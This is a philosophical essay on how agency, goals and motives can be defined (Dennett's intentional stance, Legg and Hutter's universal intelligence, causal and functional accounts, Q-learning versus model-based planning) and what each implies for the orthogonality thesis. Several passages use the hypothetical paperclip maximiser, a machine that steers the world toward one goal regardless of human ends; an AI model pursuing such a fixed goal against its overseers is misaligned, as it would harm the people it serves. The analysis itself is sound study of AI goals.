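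A utility function in the behaviourist sense only summarises behaviour, so an engineer cannot edit it to change what the agent does. If the behaviour changes, even because the agent plans better, there is a new function that the new behaviour maximises perfectly. The function also cannot distinguish a lack of intelligence from a peculiar goal. A superintelligence whose only aim was never to move would behave exactly like a rock, and the same function would describe both. According to the thesis, intelligence and goals can vary independently, so it requires some way to tell which part of a system's behaviour is due to its goal and which to its intelligence. The fact that the system maximises some utility function does not provide this, and it does not show that the system has motives either.

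## Definitions of agency that require no internal motivation

A rock maximises a utility function, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. Several definitions of agency are meant to exclude rocks without requiring an agent to have anything like a desire inside it. Some depend on how a system performs, some on how best to predict it, and one on how it would behave if the world were different. They classify thermostats and other hard cases differently, so the orthogonality thesis means something slightly different under each.

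### Perceiving, acting and earning reward

AI textbooks usually define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009), which collects several definitions of software agents, gives the example of a robot with cameras and range finders for sensors and parts of its body for effectors. A thermostat also qualifies, since it has a thermometer and a switch. So do a bacterium, a chess engine and, if reading and writing text count as perceiving and acting, a language model. This definition suits engineers, who need a word for whatever program they are building. But it doesn't mention goals, so it can't explain what it means for two agents to have different goals.

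Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, brought in goals by way of a reward. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is wider than skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, because it measures success, whatever produces it. Their agent is a function π that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. They place no limits on what goes on inside, so π could be a program that outputs the digits of a number, or a person pressing buttons. The environment μ is a similar function, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The agent's universal intelligence is then

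Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a game with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description.

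An agent that acts at random scores poorly because it misses even the simplest regularities. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, since chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this justification. Legg and Hutter concede that the weights depend on the language in which the programs are written, and that a different language could reverse the ranking of two agents.

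AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment.

AIXI's reward comes from its environment. Legg and Hutter chose to have the environment send a signal that indicates how good the agent's situation is, because building a goal into the agent would have limited each agent to one goal. In a narrow sense, every agent in their framework has the same goal, which is to collect reward, and the environment determines what that involves.

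The paperclip maximiser fits this framework badly. In an environment that rewards winning at draughts, it would have no reason to win unless it expected winning to lead to more paperclips. It might therefore earn little reward in most environments, however well it could plan. Υ is a poor choice for the intelligence axis in Bostrom's thesis, because an agent can score highly only if it behaves as though it wanted reward. The thesis needs a measure of how well an agent could pursue a given goal if it had that goal.

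### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed a different test in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and defended it in *True Believers* (1981). He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour this last method predicts "reliably and voluminously". Dennett holds that being such a system is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

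Not everything passes Dennett's test, because the intentional stance has to add predictive power. Dennett imagines someone claiming that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already, and the person making the claim chose the desire to fit. The stance does help with a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its moves by tracing its circuits, but a player can often predict that it will leave a knight alone if taking it would lose it a rook.

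The thermostat only just qualifies, and Dennett calls it a degenerate case. He says the method works on clams and even plants, so it presumably works on bacteria. A language model partway through a long programming task seems to qualify easily, since the practical way to predict its next step is to ask what it is trying to do and what it has found out so far.

Dennett thinks the inside of a system matters. A simple thermostat has a state we might call a belief that the room is too cold, but if an engineer connected the same mechanism to a water tank, that state would be about the water instead. Suppose the thermostat could also see people shivering, infer that it is probably cold from learning that it is in Winnipeg in December, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each new ability would require more internal structure and make the mechanism harder to move to another job. Rich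 behaviour is therefore evidence of a complicated interior, but Dennett does not require that interior to contain a separate part for each desire. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compares the rules of an agent's thinking to the principles of aerodynamics, which apply to a bird's wing although no part of the wing represents them.

### Agents and devices

Dennett left it vague how much better the intentional stance must predict. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a probability. A device description specifies directly what a system outputs for each input. An agent description specifies a utility function and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for it. An observer who begins by thinking the two kinds of description equally likely can apply Bayes' rule:

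P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is the same average for the device descriptions.

They tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals they considered were to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the natural logarithm of its behaviour's probability was −11.31 for agents and −18.16 for devices. G was therefore about 940 (e^6.85) times as large as D, which gave a probability of about 99.9 per cent that the triangle was an agent. A triangle that ran in circles was almost certainly a device. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, neither kind of description predicted its moves well, but the device descriptions did slightly better and received a probability of 92 per cent.

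The method can also allow for mistakes and changes of goal. It classified one triangle as an agent even though the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The method classified it as an agent only when Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal.

Some of these verdicts depend on which goals are listed. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, because "turn when there is a wall in front" was a good short description and no balloon explained its path. An observer might naturally suggest avoiding walls as a goal, but it was not one of the four listed.

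Orseau and colleagues also discuss some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. The thermostat is borderline because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. One of the neural networks in the Go program AlphaGo plays well without looking ahead. As with a chess engine, its aim is much simpler to describe than its mechanism, so it counts as an agent whether or not anything inside it represents winning.

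### Behaviour in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This excludes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, since the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider. The paper objects that a method like that of Orseau and colleagues might mistake such a rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

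Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is then

- 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it tries to go right, and
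- 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 if it tries to go left.

The mouse should go right. If the researchers move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it should go left. It should also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. If the mouse changes direction in both cases, it meets the definition.

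A further experiment can separate final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose the researchers give the mouse cheese regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The test relies only on behaviour, even though the distinction seems to be about motives. It works only if the researchers can break the link between the means and the end, and the mouse learns that they have.

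The thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy stops changing once training ends. A single bacterium may fail for the same reason, although its evolving lineage passes. Deep Blue would probably fail too. Legg and Hutter remark that a change to the rules of chess would have made it useless without human help, whereas Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player.

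The language model is harder to classify. Its weights usually stay fixed after training, but if a user tells it that a command now does something different, it will often act accordingly. One could describe this as a change of policy or as the same policy applied to a new input. Whether the model counts as an agent under the definition depends on which description one chooses.

### Measuring goal-directedness

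Goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure it by how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U than by guessing at random. Because the system may pursue U badly, they consider different levels of success and, for each, predict its actions with the most random policy that achieves that level. In a single decision, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β represents competence. At β = 0 the policy acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more reliably.

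Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best-fitting β satisfies

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8,

which gives β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The mouse's score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to what it does, minus the same average for random guessing:

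0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The scores measure how strongly the mouse's behaviour supports the model over random choice. If a mouse goes towards the cheese in eight runs out of ten, its record is about seven times as likely under the model as under random choice. If it does so in all ten, its record is 1,024 times as likely.

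A rock scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off scores 0.69 per decision for room temperature, as much as the perfect mouse. A chess engine that always found the single best of 30 moves could score up to ln 30, or about 3.4, per move. A language model's score depends on which outcomes one considers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy has the highest possible score if utility can depend on the system's own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. One could instead measure it towards something the text affects, such as whether a program runs.

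A system can score high only if its goal is hard to reach by accident. In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region that counted as the goal. The score for that goal fell even though the policy was optimal each time, because success was weaker evidence that the system was aiming at anything.

Two features of the measure make it awkward for a thesis about final goals. First, β can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The score doesn't distinguish between being very good at avoiding cheese and being perfectly bad at getting it. Second, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a target only through some intermediate variables, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. If a paperclip maximiser could affect the number of paperclips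 only through deliveries of steel, it would appear at least as goal-directed towards steel deliveries as towards paperclips. The experiment with the cheese handouts suggests how to tell these two goals apart, but this would require breaking the link between steel and paperclips and telling the machine about the change.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

All these tests require the observer to choose something, such as a programming language, a list of goals or a set of variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if their model omits the variable an agent values, the method will label that variable's causes as the agent's goals. An observer who recorded steel deliveries but not paperclips would conclude that the paperclip maximiser wanted steel.

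Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. In the account they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs. In their view, an observer can only decide whether a system meets each condition by first making an arbitrary choice, and they call these choices together a reference frame. The boundary of a person feeling their way with a stick might or might not include the stick. Whether an action originates in a system depends on which causes the observer includes. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that as its goal. A fixed rule for responding to inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself must change. The language model that learns of a changed command raises this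 last problem.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. They make a good case that choosing a frame is always necessary, but it doesn't follow that all frames are equally good. They leave open how to choose one, and suggest that one might prefer frames that predict or explain more.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want cheese, that particular piece, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour so far may fit all three. Goals are even harder to infer when there are two mice. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to guess which before deciding what to do.

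Rajcic and Søgaard also do not think that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for such a test to work, though they admit that the classifiers may have been at fault. The failure of one crude method on simple networks is weak evidence that no method could succeed.

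Dennett had anticipated the general worry and thought it would be intolerable if a creature had beliefs from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He replies in *True Believers* that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but the facts about whether it would succeed are "perfectly objective". He imagines Martians who can use physics alone to predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes while ordering 500 shares. They would be missing a real pattern if they didn't also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

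*Real Patterns* makes this more exact. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The bars would still be there even if someone who saw the same data as a string of digits never noticed them.

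A definition of agency that depends on an observer's choices does not seem to make agency a matter of whim. Once the observer has fixed the variables and a way of measuring simplicity, there is a fact about how well a goal predicts what a system does. Similarly, a train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but there is a correct answer in each case.

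Dennett's account does not guarantee that a system has a single goal. He accepts that two people could find different patterns in the same data and both get rich by betting on them, with nothing to show that one is right and the other wrong. He thinks radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being are a negligible problem in practice. They may be a larger problem for an unfamiliar machine that people have observed in only a narrow range of situations.

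### The thesis as a near-theorem

Under a behavioural definition, the orthogonality thesis is easy to prove. Suppose a machine chooses between two actions three times, and makes one of two observations after each choice. Depending on what it has observed, it can face one situation at its first choice, two at its second and four at its third. A deterministic policy picks one action in each of these seven situations, so there are 2^7 = 128 such policies. If we know how likely each observation is after each action, then for any computable way of scoring outcomes, such as counting paperclips, happy people or grains of sand, every policy has an expected score, and at least one of the 128 must have the highest.

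The same argument works for any finite number of actions, observations and steps. If the future is endless, the argument requires a further condition, such as giving less weight to distant rewards. Orseau and colleagues use this condition to define a best policy for any utility function. If an agent with a certain goal is anything that follows a policy that serves the goal well, then there is a possible agent for every computable goal.

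The model of MacDermott and colleagues has something like Bostrom's two axes. One can combine any utility function U with any level of competence β, except that at β = 0 the system acts at random whatever U is. But β measures success at a single task rather than general skill at planning. An enormous table that listed the best action for making paperclips in every situation would have the highest possible β without planning. The proof also doesn't show that such a table, or a program that does the same job, could fit inside a real machine.

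In this form the thesis is nearly a mathematical truth, but if it covers even a rock, it gives us no reason to expect anything in particular of an intelligent machine. To be informative, it has to exclude contrived goals. Orseau and colleagues in effect do this with the simplicity condition, and MacDermott and colleagues can do it by restricting utility to outcomes. Dennett asks instead for predictions that the observer could not easily have made otherwise, and Kenton and colleagues change the world and see whether the system responds.

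The paperclip goal meets all these restrictions. It is short, it concerns things outside the machine, and a capable machine pursuing it would change its methods if steel became scarce. The thesis then implies that some possible system would keep steering the world towards paperclips through many changes of circumstance, whether or not it values paperclips.

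## Internal motivational states: desires and represented goals

A machine could keep steering the world towards paperclips without containing anything that represents paperclips. Many philosophers would deny that such a machine wants them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, most of those who explain actions by beliefs and desires think an agent has a desire only if it has the right kind of internal state, with the right content. An internal motivational state, in this sense, represents or ranks outcomes and, together with the system's information, causes its actions, so behaviour is evidence of the state. If having a goal requires such a state, the orthogonality thesis becomes a claim about how one could build a mind.

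### Hume's theory and direction of fit

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Arithmetic affects what people do only through their practical concerns, as when a merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Reasoning about causes shows what leads to what, but this knowledge won't move someone who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Learning that a tree bears figs will lead someone to walk to it only if they want figs or something that figs could get them.

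Hume concluded that a desire conflicts with reason only if it comes with a false belief, either about the thing desired or about how to get it. Someone who wants a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent will stop wanting it once they learn that it doesn't. Hume held that, without a false belief, even preferring "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger is not unreasonable. By the same argument, a paperclip maximiser with true beliefs about paperclips would make no mistake that better reasoning could correct.

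Hume argued that a desire cannot be false because it is not a copy of anything. He thought that being angry, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, does not refer to any further object. Philosophers now usually treat desires as representing things, since a desire for figs is about figs. They can still accept Hume's conclusion if desires represent their objects differently from how beliefs do.

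Philosophers usually call this difference direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it in 1957 with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he can't correct his mistake by changing the list. But if the detective wrote down "butter" instead, he should correct his record. A desire is like the shopping list, and a belief is like the detective's record.

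Michael Smith turned this image into a definition in a 1987 paper on Hume's theory of motivation. A belief that something is true tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is false, while a desire for it to be true tends to persist and disposes the person to make it true. Smith then argued that anyone with a motivating reason has a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit. Since desires are the states that the world must fit, he concluded that every motivating reason includes a desire.

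Smith's definition is open to objections. Sobel and Copp worry that direction of fit was supposed to concern how a state depends on the facts, whereas Smith's test concerns how it responds to a perception, which is another state of the same mind. There are also apparent counterexamples. A football supporter may stop wanting the team to win the league after seeing it fall hopelessly behind, and a zealot may still believe a prophecy the day after it fails. These cases don't refute Smith, because he describes only tendencies, but they suggest that we have to look at how a state works with many others before calling it a desire.

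Smith counted hopes and wishes, along with desires, as "pro-attitudes", a term he took from Donald Davidson. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare warn that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, it is trivially true that every action involves one. Hume's theory would then be as empty as the claim that every policy maximises some utility function. To have content, the theory must mean that what moves an agent is distinct from the information the agent acts on, so that one could in principle change without the other.

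### Reasons as causes

Davidson supplied the causal part of the theory in 1963. On his account, a person who acts for a reason has a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind, and the attitude and belief together cause the action. Suppose a woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes that flipping it will turn on the lamp, and she unknowingly alerts a burglar as well. Davidson counts all this as one event, and it is her action because she did it intentionally under at least one description, "turning on the light".

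According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson argues that reasons must be causes because people often have several reasons for an action but act on only one. Suppose a man visits a rich aunt he is fond of, and he also hopes to inherit her money. Either attitude would make sense of the visit, so if he went purely out of fondness, that must be because the fondness caused the visit and the hope did not. Someone who defines motives by behaviour can draw this distinction only by asking what the man would do in other circumstances, for instance if the aunt lost her fortune.

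The attitudes also have to cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand goes slack. His desire and belief have caused exactly what they would justify, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Similarly, a chess program might give a position such a high score that the number overflowed its place in memory and corrupted the next instruction, which then happened to produce the move leading to that position. Philosophers call these deviant causal chains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as the most serious problem for the standard theory. A definition of agency based on inner causes therefore relies on a notion of normal causation that nobody has fully explained.

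In its general form, the standard theory says that a being can act intentionally if it has the right functional organisation, whatever it is made of. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have the necessary attitudes, but others ascribe them to animals whenever that best explains what the animals do. One can also accept the theory as an account of one important kind of agency and allow simpler kinds that involve no representations, in which case a bacterium might be an agent without having desires.

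### Wanting without feeling

Hume held that passion governs reason, but he did not think that every desire involves strong feeling. He wrote that some desires are calm and "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". People mistake them for reason because they notice no emotion. For example, someone may pay into a pension for thirty years without ever feeling a craving for it.

On a functional account, a state is a motive because of what it does in the system, and whether it feels like anything is a separate question. Dung adopts this position for intentional action, but grants that assuming such action needs no consciousness is controversial.

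The word "drive" causes confusion here because it has two uses. Bostrom avoided it for machines because it suggests a felt urge. The philosopher Kim Sterelny uses it to distinguish drives from desires by their structure. A desire for water represents water, whereas a thirst drive might be a mechanism that makes a dehydrated animal restless until it happens to drink. Sterelny argues that an explanation in terms of drives can sometimes be as good as one in terms of desires. A goal in the functional sense need not involve a felt urge, but it must represent its object, which Sterelny's drives may not do.

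The thermostat is a useful test of how much content a represented goal needs. Nothing in it represents the fact that heating warms a room, although its dial, set to 20 degrees, looks rather like a representation of a target. If it were connected to a cooler instead of a heater, it would keep switching the cooler on when the room was cold. The setting triggers a response without being combined with information about what that response will bring about.

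### Goal-directed control and habit

Dung describes two ways a system can control its behaviour. In goal-directed control, it has one representation of how valuable various outcomes are and another of which actions lead to them, and it uses both to calculate each action's expected value. In habitual control, it stores the values of the actions themselves. It has learned that an action tends to turn out well in a certain situation, but it does not represent the outcome that made the action worthwhile. Psychologists have a way of testing for goal-directed control.

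Researchers can test whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome by changing the outcome's value without giving the animal any new experience of the action that leads to it. In experiments that began in the early 1980s, psychologists trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness away from the lever. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those with less training pressed it less than before, which suggests they had been pressing for the sake of the food. Rats that had trained for much longer tended to go on pressing. The same animal can therefore perform an action to reach a goal at one stage and only out of habit at another.

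A small calculation shows why the test works. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes two learning programs that correspond closely to the two kinds of control. One is Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each step it compares the stored value with what it has just found out, using the difference

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

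where R is the reward it received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is the discount on later rewards. It then moves the stored value some way towards the new estimate. The other program, R-Max, keeps a table of which situations follow from which actions and a separate table of the reward to expect in each situation. It chooses an action by looking ahead through the first table and adding up rewards from the second.

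Suppose each program controls a simulated rat in a maze. From a hall, the left passage leads to a room with a box of cheese and the right passage to a room with a box of grain. In either room, the rat can only open the box and eat. Cheese is worth 10 and grain 6, with γ = 0.9. After enough practice, the Q-learner stores 10 for opening the cheese box and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for going left. It stores 6 for opening the grain box and 5.4 for going right. R-Max stores none of these action values but calculates the same 9 and 5.4 by looking ahead. Both rats go left every time, so we couldn't tell them apart from their behaviour so far.

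The experimenter takes both rats out of the maze and feeds them cheese that makes them ill, so cheese is now worth −5. R-Max changes one entry in its reward table. Back in the hall, it calculates 0.9 × −5 = −4.5 for going left and 5.4 for going right, so it goes right on its first attempt. The Q-learner has learned at most that eating cheese outside the maze was a bad idea. Its stored value for going left is still 9, so it goes left, opens the box and eats the cheese.

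If each lesson moves a stored value halfway to the new estimate, the Q-learner makes the same mistake three times:

| Run after the illness | Stored value of going left | Stored value of going right | What the Q-learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 5.40 | goes left and eats the cheese |
| 2 | 9.00 | 5.40 | goes left and eats the cheese |
| 3 | 5.63 | 5.40 | goes left and eats the cheese |
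| 4 | 2.25 | 5.40 | goes right |

The first bad meal lowers only the value of opening the box. The value of going left starts to fall on the second run, when the rat reaches the room where opening the box is now worth less.

Dung accepts that habitual control still shows preferences between states of the world, and under a behavioural definition both rats would count as wanting cheese. But if a motive must represent or rank outcomes, only R-Max wants cheese, because only R-Max stores a value for cheese and uses it to choose.

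Passing the test is not conclusive. The Q-learner would also have turned right at once if its input had included a signal for whether cheese was currently safe and it had trained under both conditions, because it would have stored separate values for each condition. An experimenter therefore has to change an outcome in a way that training didn't cover, which is hard to do for a system trained on a large share of what people have written.

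AI researchers have a similar definition. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. R-Max is clearly an optimiser. The Q-learner is a borderline case, since it picks the action with the highest stored score, but the scores are attached to actions and don't represent what the actions are for.

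This definition depends heavily on the word "explicitly". Dennett reports a designer's remark that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark fairly predicted how the program played, although nothing in its code stated that aim. When a program's objective is a line of text, anyone who reads it can see whether an aim is there. A neural network's objective, if it has one, may be spread over millions of numbers, and researchers would have to show that some pattern among them plays the same role as R-Max's reward table.

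### Which systems have motives

Butlin requires less for agency. An agent must have learned to respond selectively to its inputs, and its learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it learns to do things because of what they make possible later. The second condition separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning, in which a system receives the correct output for each input and adjusts itself to match. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, was trained by supervised learning. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it could not learn to give a label because of what that would make possible later. A reinforcement learner that plays Atari games can learn to make a move that scores nothing now but leads to a high score later.

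On this criterion, the cheese-eating Q-learner is an agent. So is a system that engineers have frozen after training, although Kenton and colleagues generally deny this. But if engineers used supervised learning to make a second network copy what a trained game-player does in every situation, the two networks would make the same moves, and Butlin would count only the original as an agent, because only it learned from consequences. He also denies that a planning program is an agent if a programmer supplied its whole model of the environment. A paperclip maximiser that came with complete knowledge of physics would therefore not be an agent until it learned something. This is a strange result if we want to know what the machine will do next, but it hardly matters in practice, because any machine that planned in the real world would have to learn.

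In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin says he thinks reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He argues that those that search forward with a model of their environment can also act for reasons. Dung replies that searching forward with a model is only goal-directed control. He holds that acting for reasons also requires beliefs that the system can combine flexibly and revise in light of evidence. He suggests that it may also require the ability to represent one's reasons as reasons and to endorse or reject them, a requirement that would exclude R-Max.

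Dung treats acting for reasons as one of five dimensions of agency. The others are goal-directedness, autonomy (functioning without outside intervention), efficacy (affecting the world without relying on someone else to act) and planning. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, scores low on efficacy but high on the other four. Dung also rated ordinary language models low on efficacy, because they only produced text for people to act on, and low on autonomy, because they waited for a prompt. These ratings are out of date for models that run commands and use websites on their own, but the dimensions still apply.

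Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They are willing to call a sponge larva an agent with a low profile, since it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle, although it has only a precursor of a nervous system. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. They note that programs that recognise digits or predict protein structures are not usually considered agents, because they take no action beyond predicting and categorising.

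In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook applies eight dimensions of agency to a system that recommends videos and receives reward for the time people spend watching. The system scores high on goal-directedness and very low on embodiment and on reflecting on its own aims. Crook defines goal-directedness as reliably bringing about particular states of affairs across varied contexts, so the high score means that the recommender tends to increase watch time. It does not establish whether anything inside the recommender represents watch time.

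Most entries on these lists describe how much a system can do, or how independently, but a planner with no arms and no internet connection could still have a definite goal. The entry that matters most for having a motive in the functional sense is what Chai and Railton call expectation. This is the capacity to combine a representation of the situation and the available behaviours with a goal or value function, and so assign each behaviour an expected value. R-Max has this capacity, and the Q-learner has at best a shortcut to it.

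List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that many AI systems have beliefs and desires. He defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a target state, a ranking of such states or an assignment of utilities to them. His evidence is that people often cannot adequately explain what these systems do by describing their low-level algorithms alone. He borrows this test from Dennett but uses it differently. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires by definition if people can reliably predict it by ascribing them, whereas List treats the success of such explanations only as evidence that the states exist, just as successful explanations in terms of gravity are evidence that gravity exists.

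List considers the objection that a language model only produces statistically likely text and gives different answers when a question is reworded, so its answers don't reflect stable beliefs. He replies with an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann that an accurate internal map of the world would help a system predict text, so training might well produce one as a by-product. He also cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates.

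An internal map of cities is good evidence for the belief half of the definition, but it doesn't show that a model prefers any of those cities. A model could represent the world in great detail because that helps it continue a text, without representing any state of the world as one to bring about. The case for desires rests mainly on how useful it is to explain a system's behavior by its goals. That usefulness varies a great deal between a chatbot that answers one question and an agent that works on a program for a day, changing its approach whenever a test fails. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's article points out, people also ascribe desires too readily, even to shapes moving in an animation.

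Butlin argued in 2022 that a language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because during training its outputs never affect its later inputs. He thought this would hold even if the model planned ahead, as long as it considered possible later words only to predict the next one better. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, where each command the model issues changes what it sees next. By his criterion, such training can produce an agent. Whether it produces represented goals or a very large collection of good habits is a further question.

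List's account of control suggests a way to test whether a state in a machine is a goal. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. A committee member's intention to vote "yes" makes this kind of difference to whether he raises his arm, but the exact pattern of firing in his brain does not, because many slightly different patterns would also have raised the arm. One would therefore alter the machine's state, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the machine begins to pursue something else.

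### Replacing the goal

This intervention is easy to perform on R-Max. If an engineer changes the value of grain from 6 to 12 in a rat that has never been ill, going right is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and going left is still worth 9, so the rat goes right. The map of the maze and the method of looking ahead are unchanged. The engineer could instead give the rat a more accurate map or let it look further ahead, which would improve its prediction and planning without changing its goal.

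In general, a planner of this kind chooses the plan a for which

Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

is highest, where the sum runs over possible outcomes s. P(s | a) is the probability the planner gives to an outcome if it carries out the plan, and U(s) is how highly it scores that outcome. Its skill at prediction lies in P, its skill at planning lies in how well it searches for a good a, and its final goal lies in U. A utility function that merely summarises behaviour cannot tell a lack of intelligence from a peculiar goal. In the planner these are separate parts, and one can inspect each of them. Armstrong makes the same point when he observes that a rational agent plans, analyses data and calculates expected results in the same way whatever its utility function.

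The planner is the best support for the thesis under a functional definition, but it has limits. Its goal can depend only on distinctions that its model represents. R-Max could not want cheese from a particular farm if its map contained only "cheese". Also, no machine can search through every plan in a complicated world, so capable planners rely on learned shortcuts, which often suit one goal better than another. A chess engine rewired to lose its queen as fast as possible could still apply the rules and look ahead, but its learned estimates of which positions are promising would be useless, and it would have to learn new ones. Swapping an intelligent agent's goal may therefore make it less capable for a while. This is compatible with the thesis, which requires only that an equally capable agent with the other goal could exist. Such an agent could have learned its shortcuts for that goal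 from the start.

A habit learner has no part that corresponds to U. To make a Q-learner seek grain instead of cheese, an engineer would have to change the stored value of every action that leads to either, or retrain it. An engineer could still produce a habit learner for any goal that a training signal can track, but the same stored values would encode both its goal and its competence.

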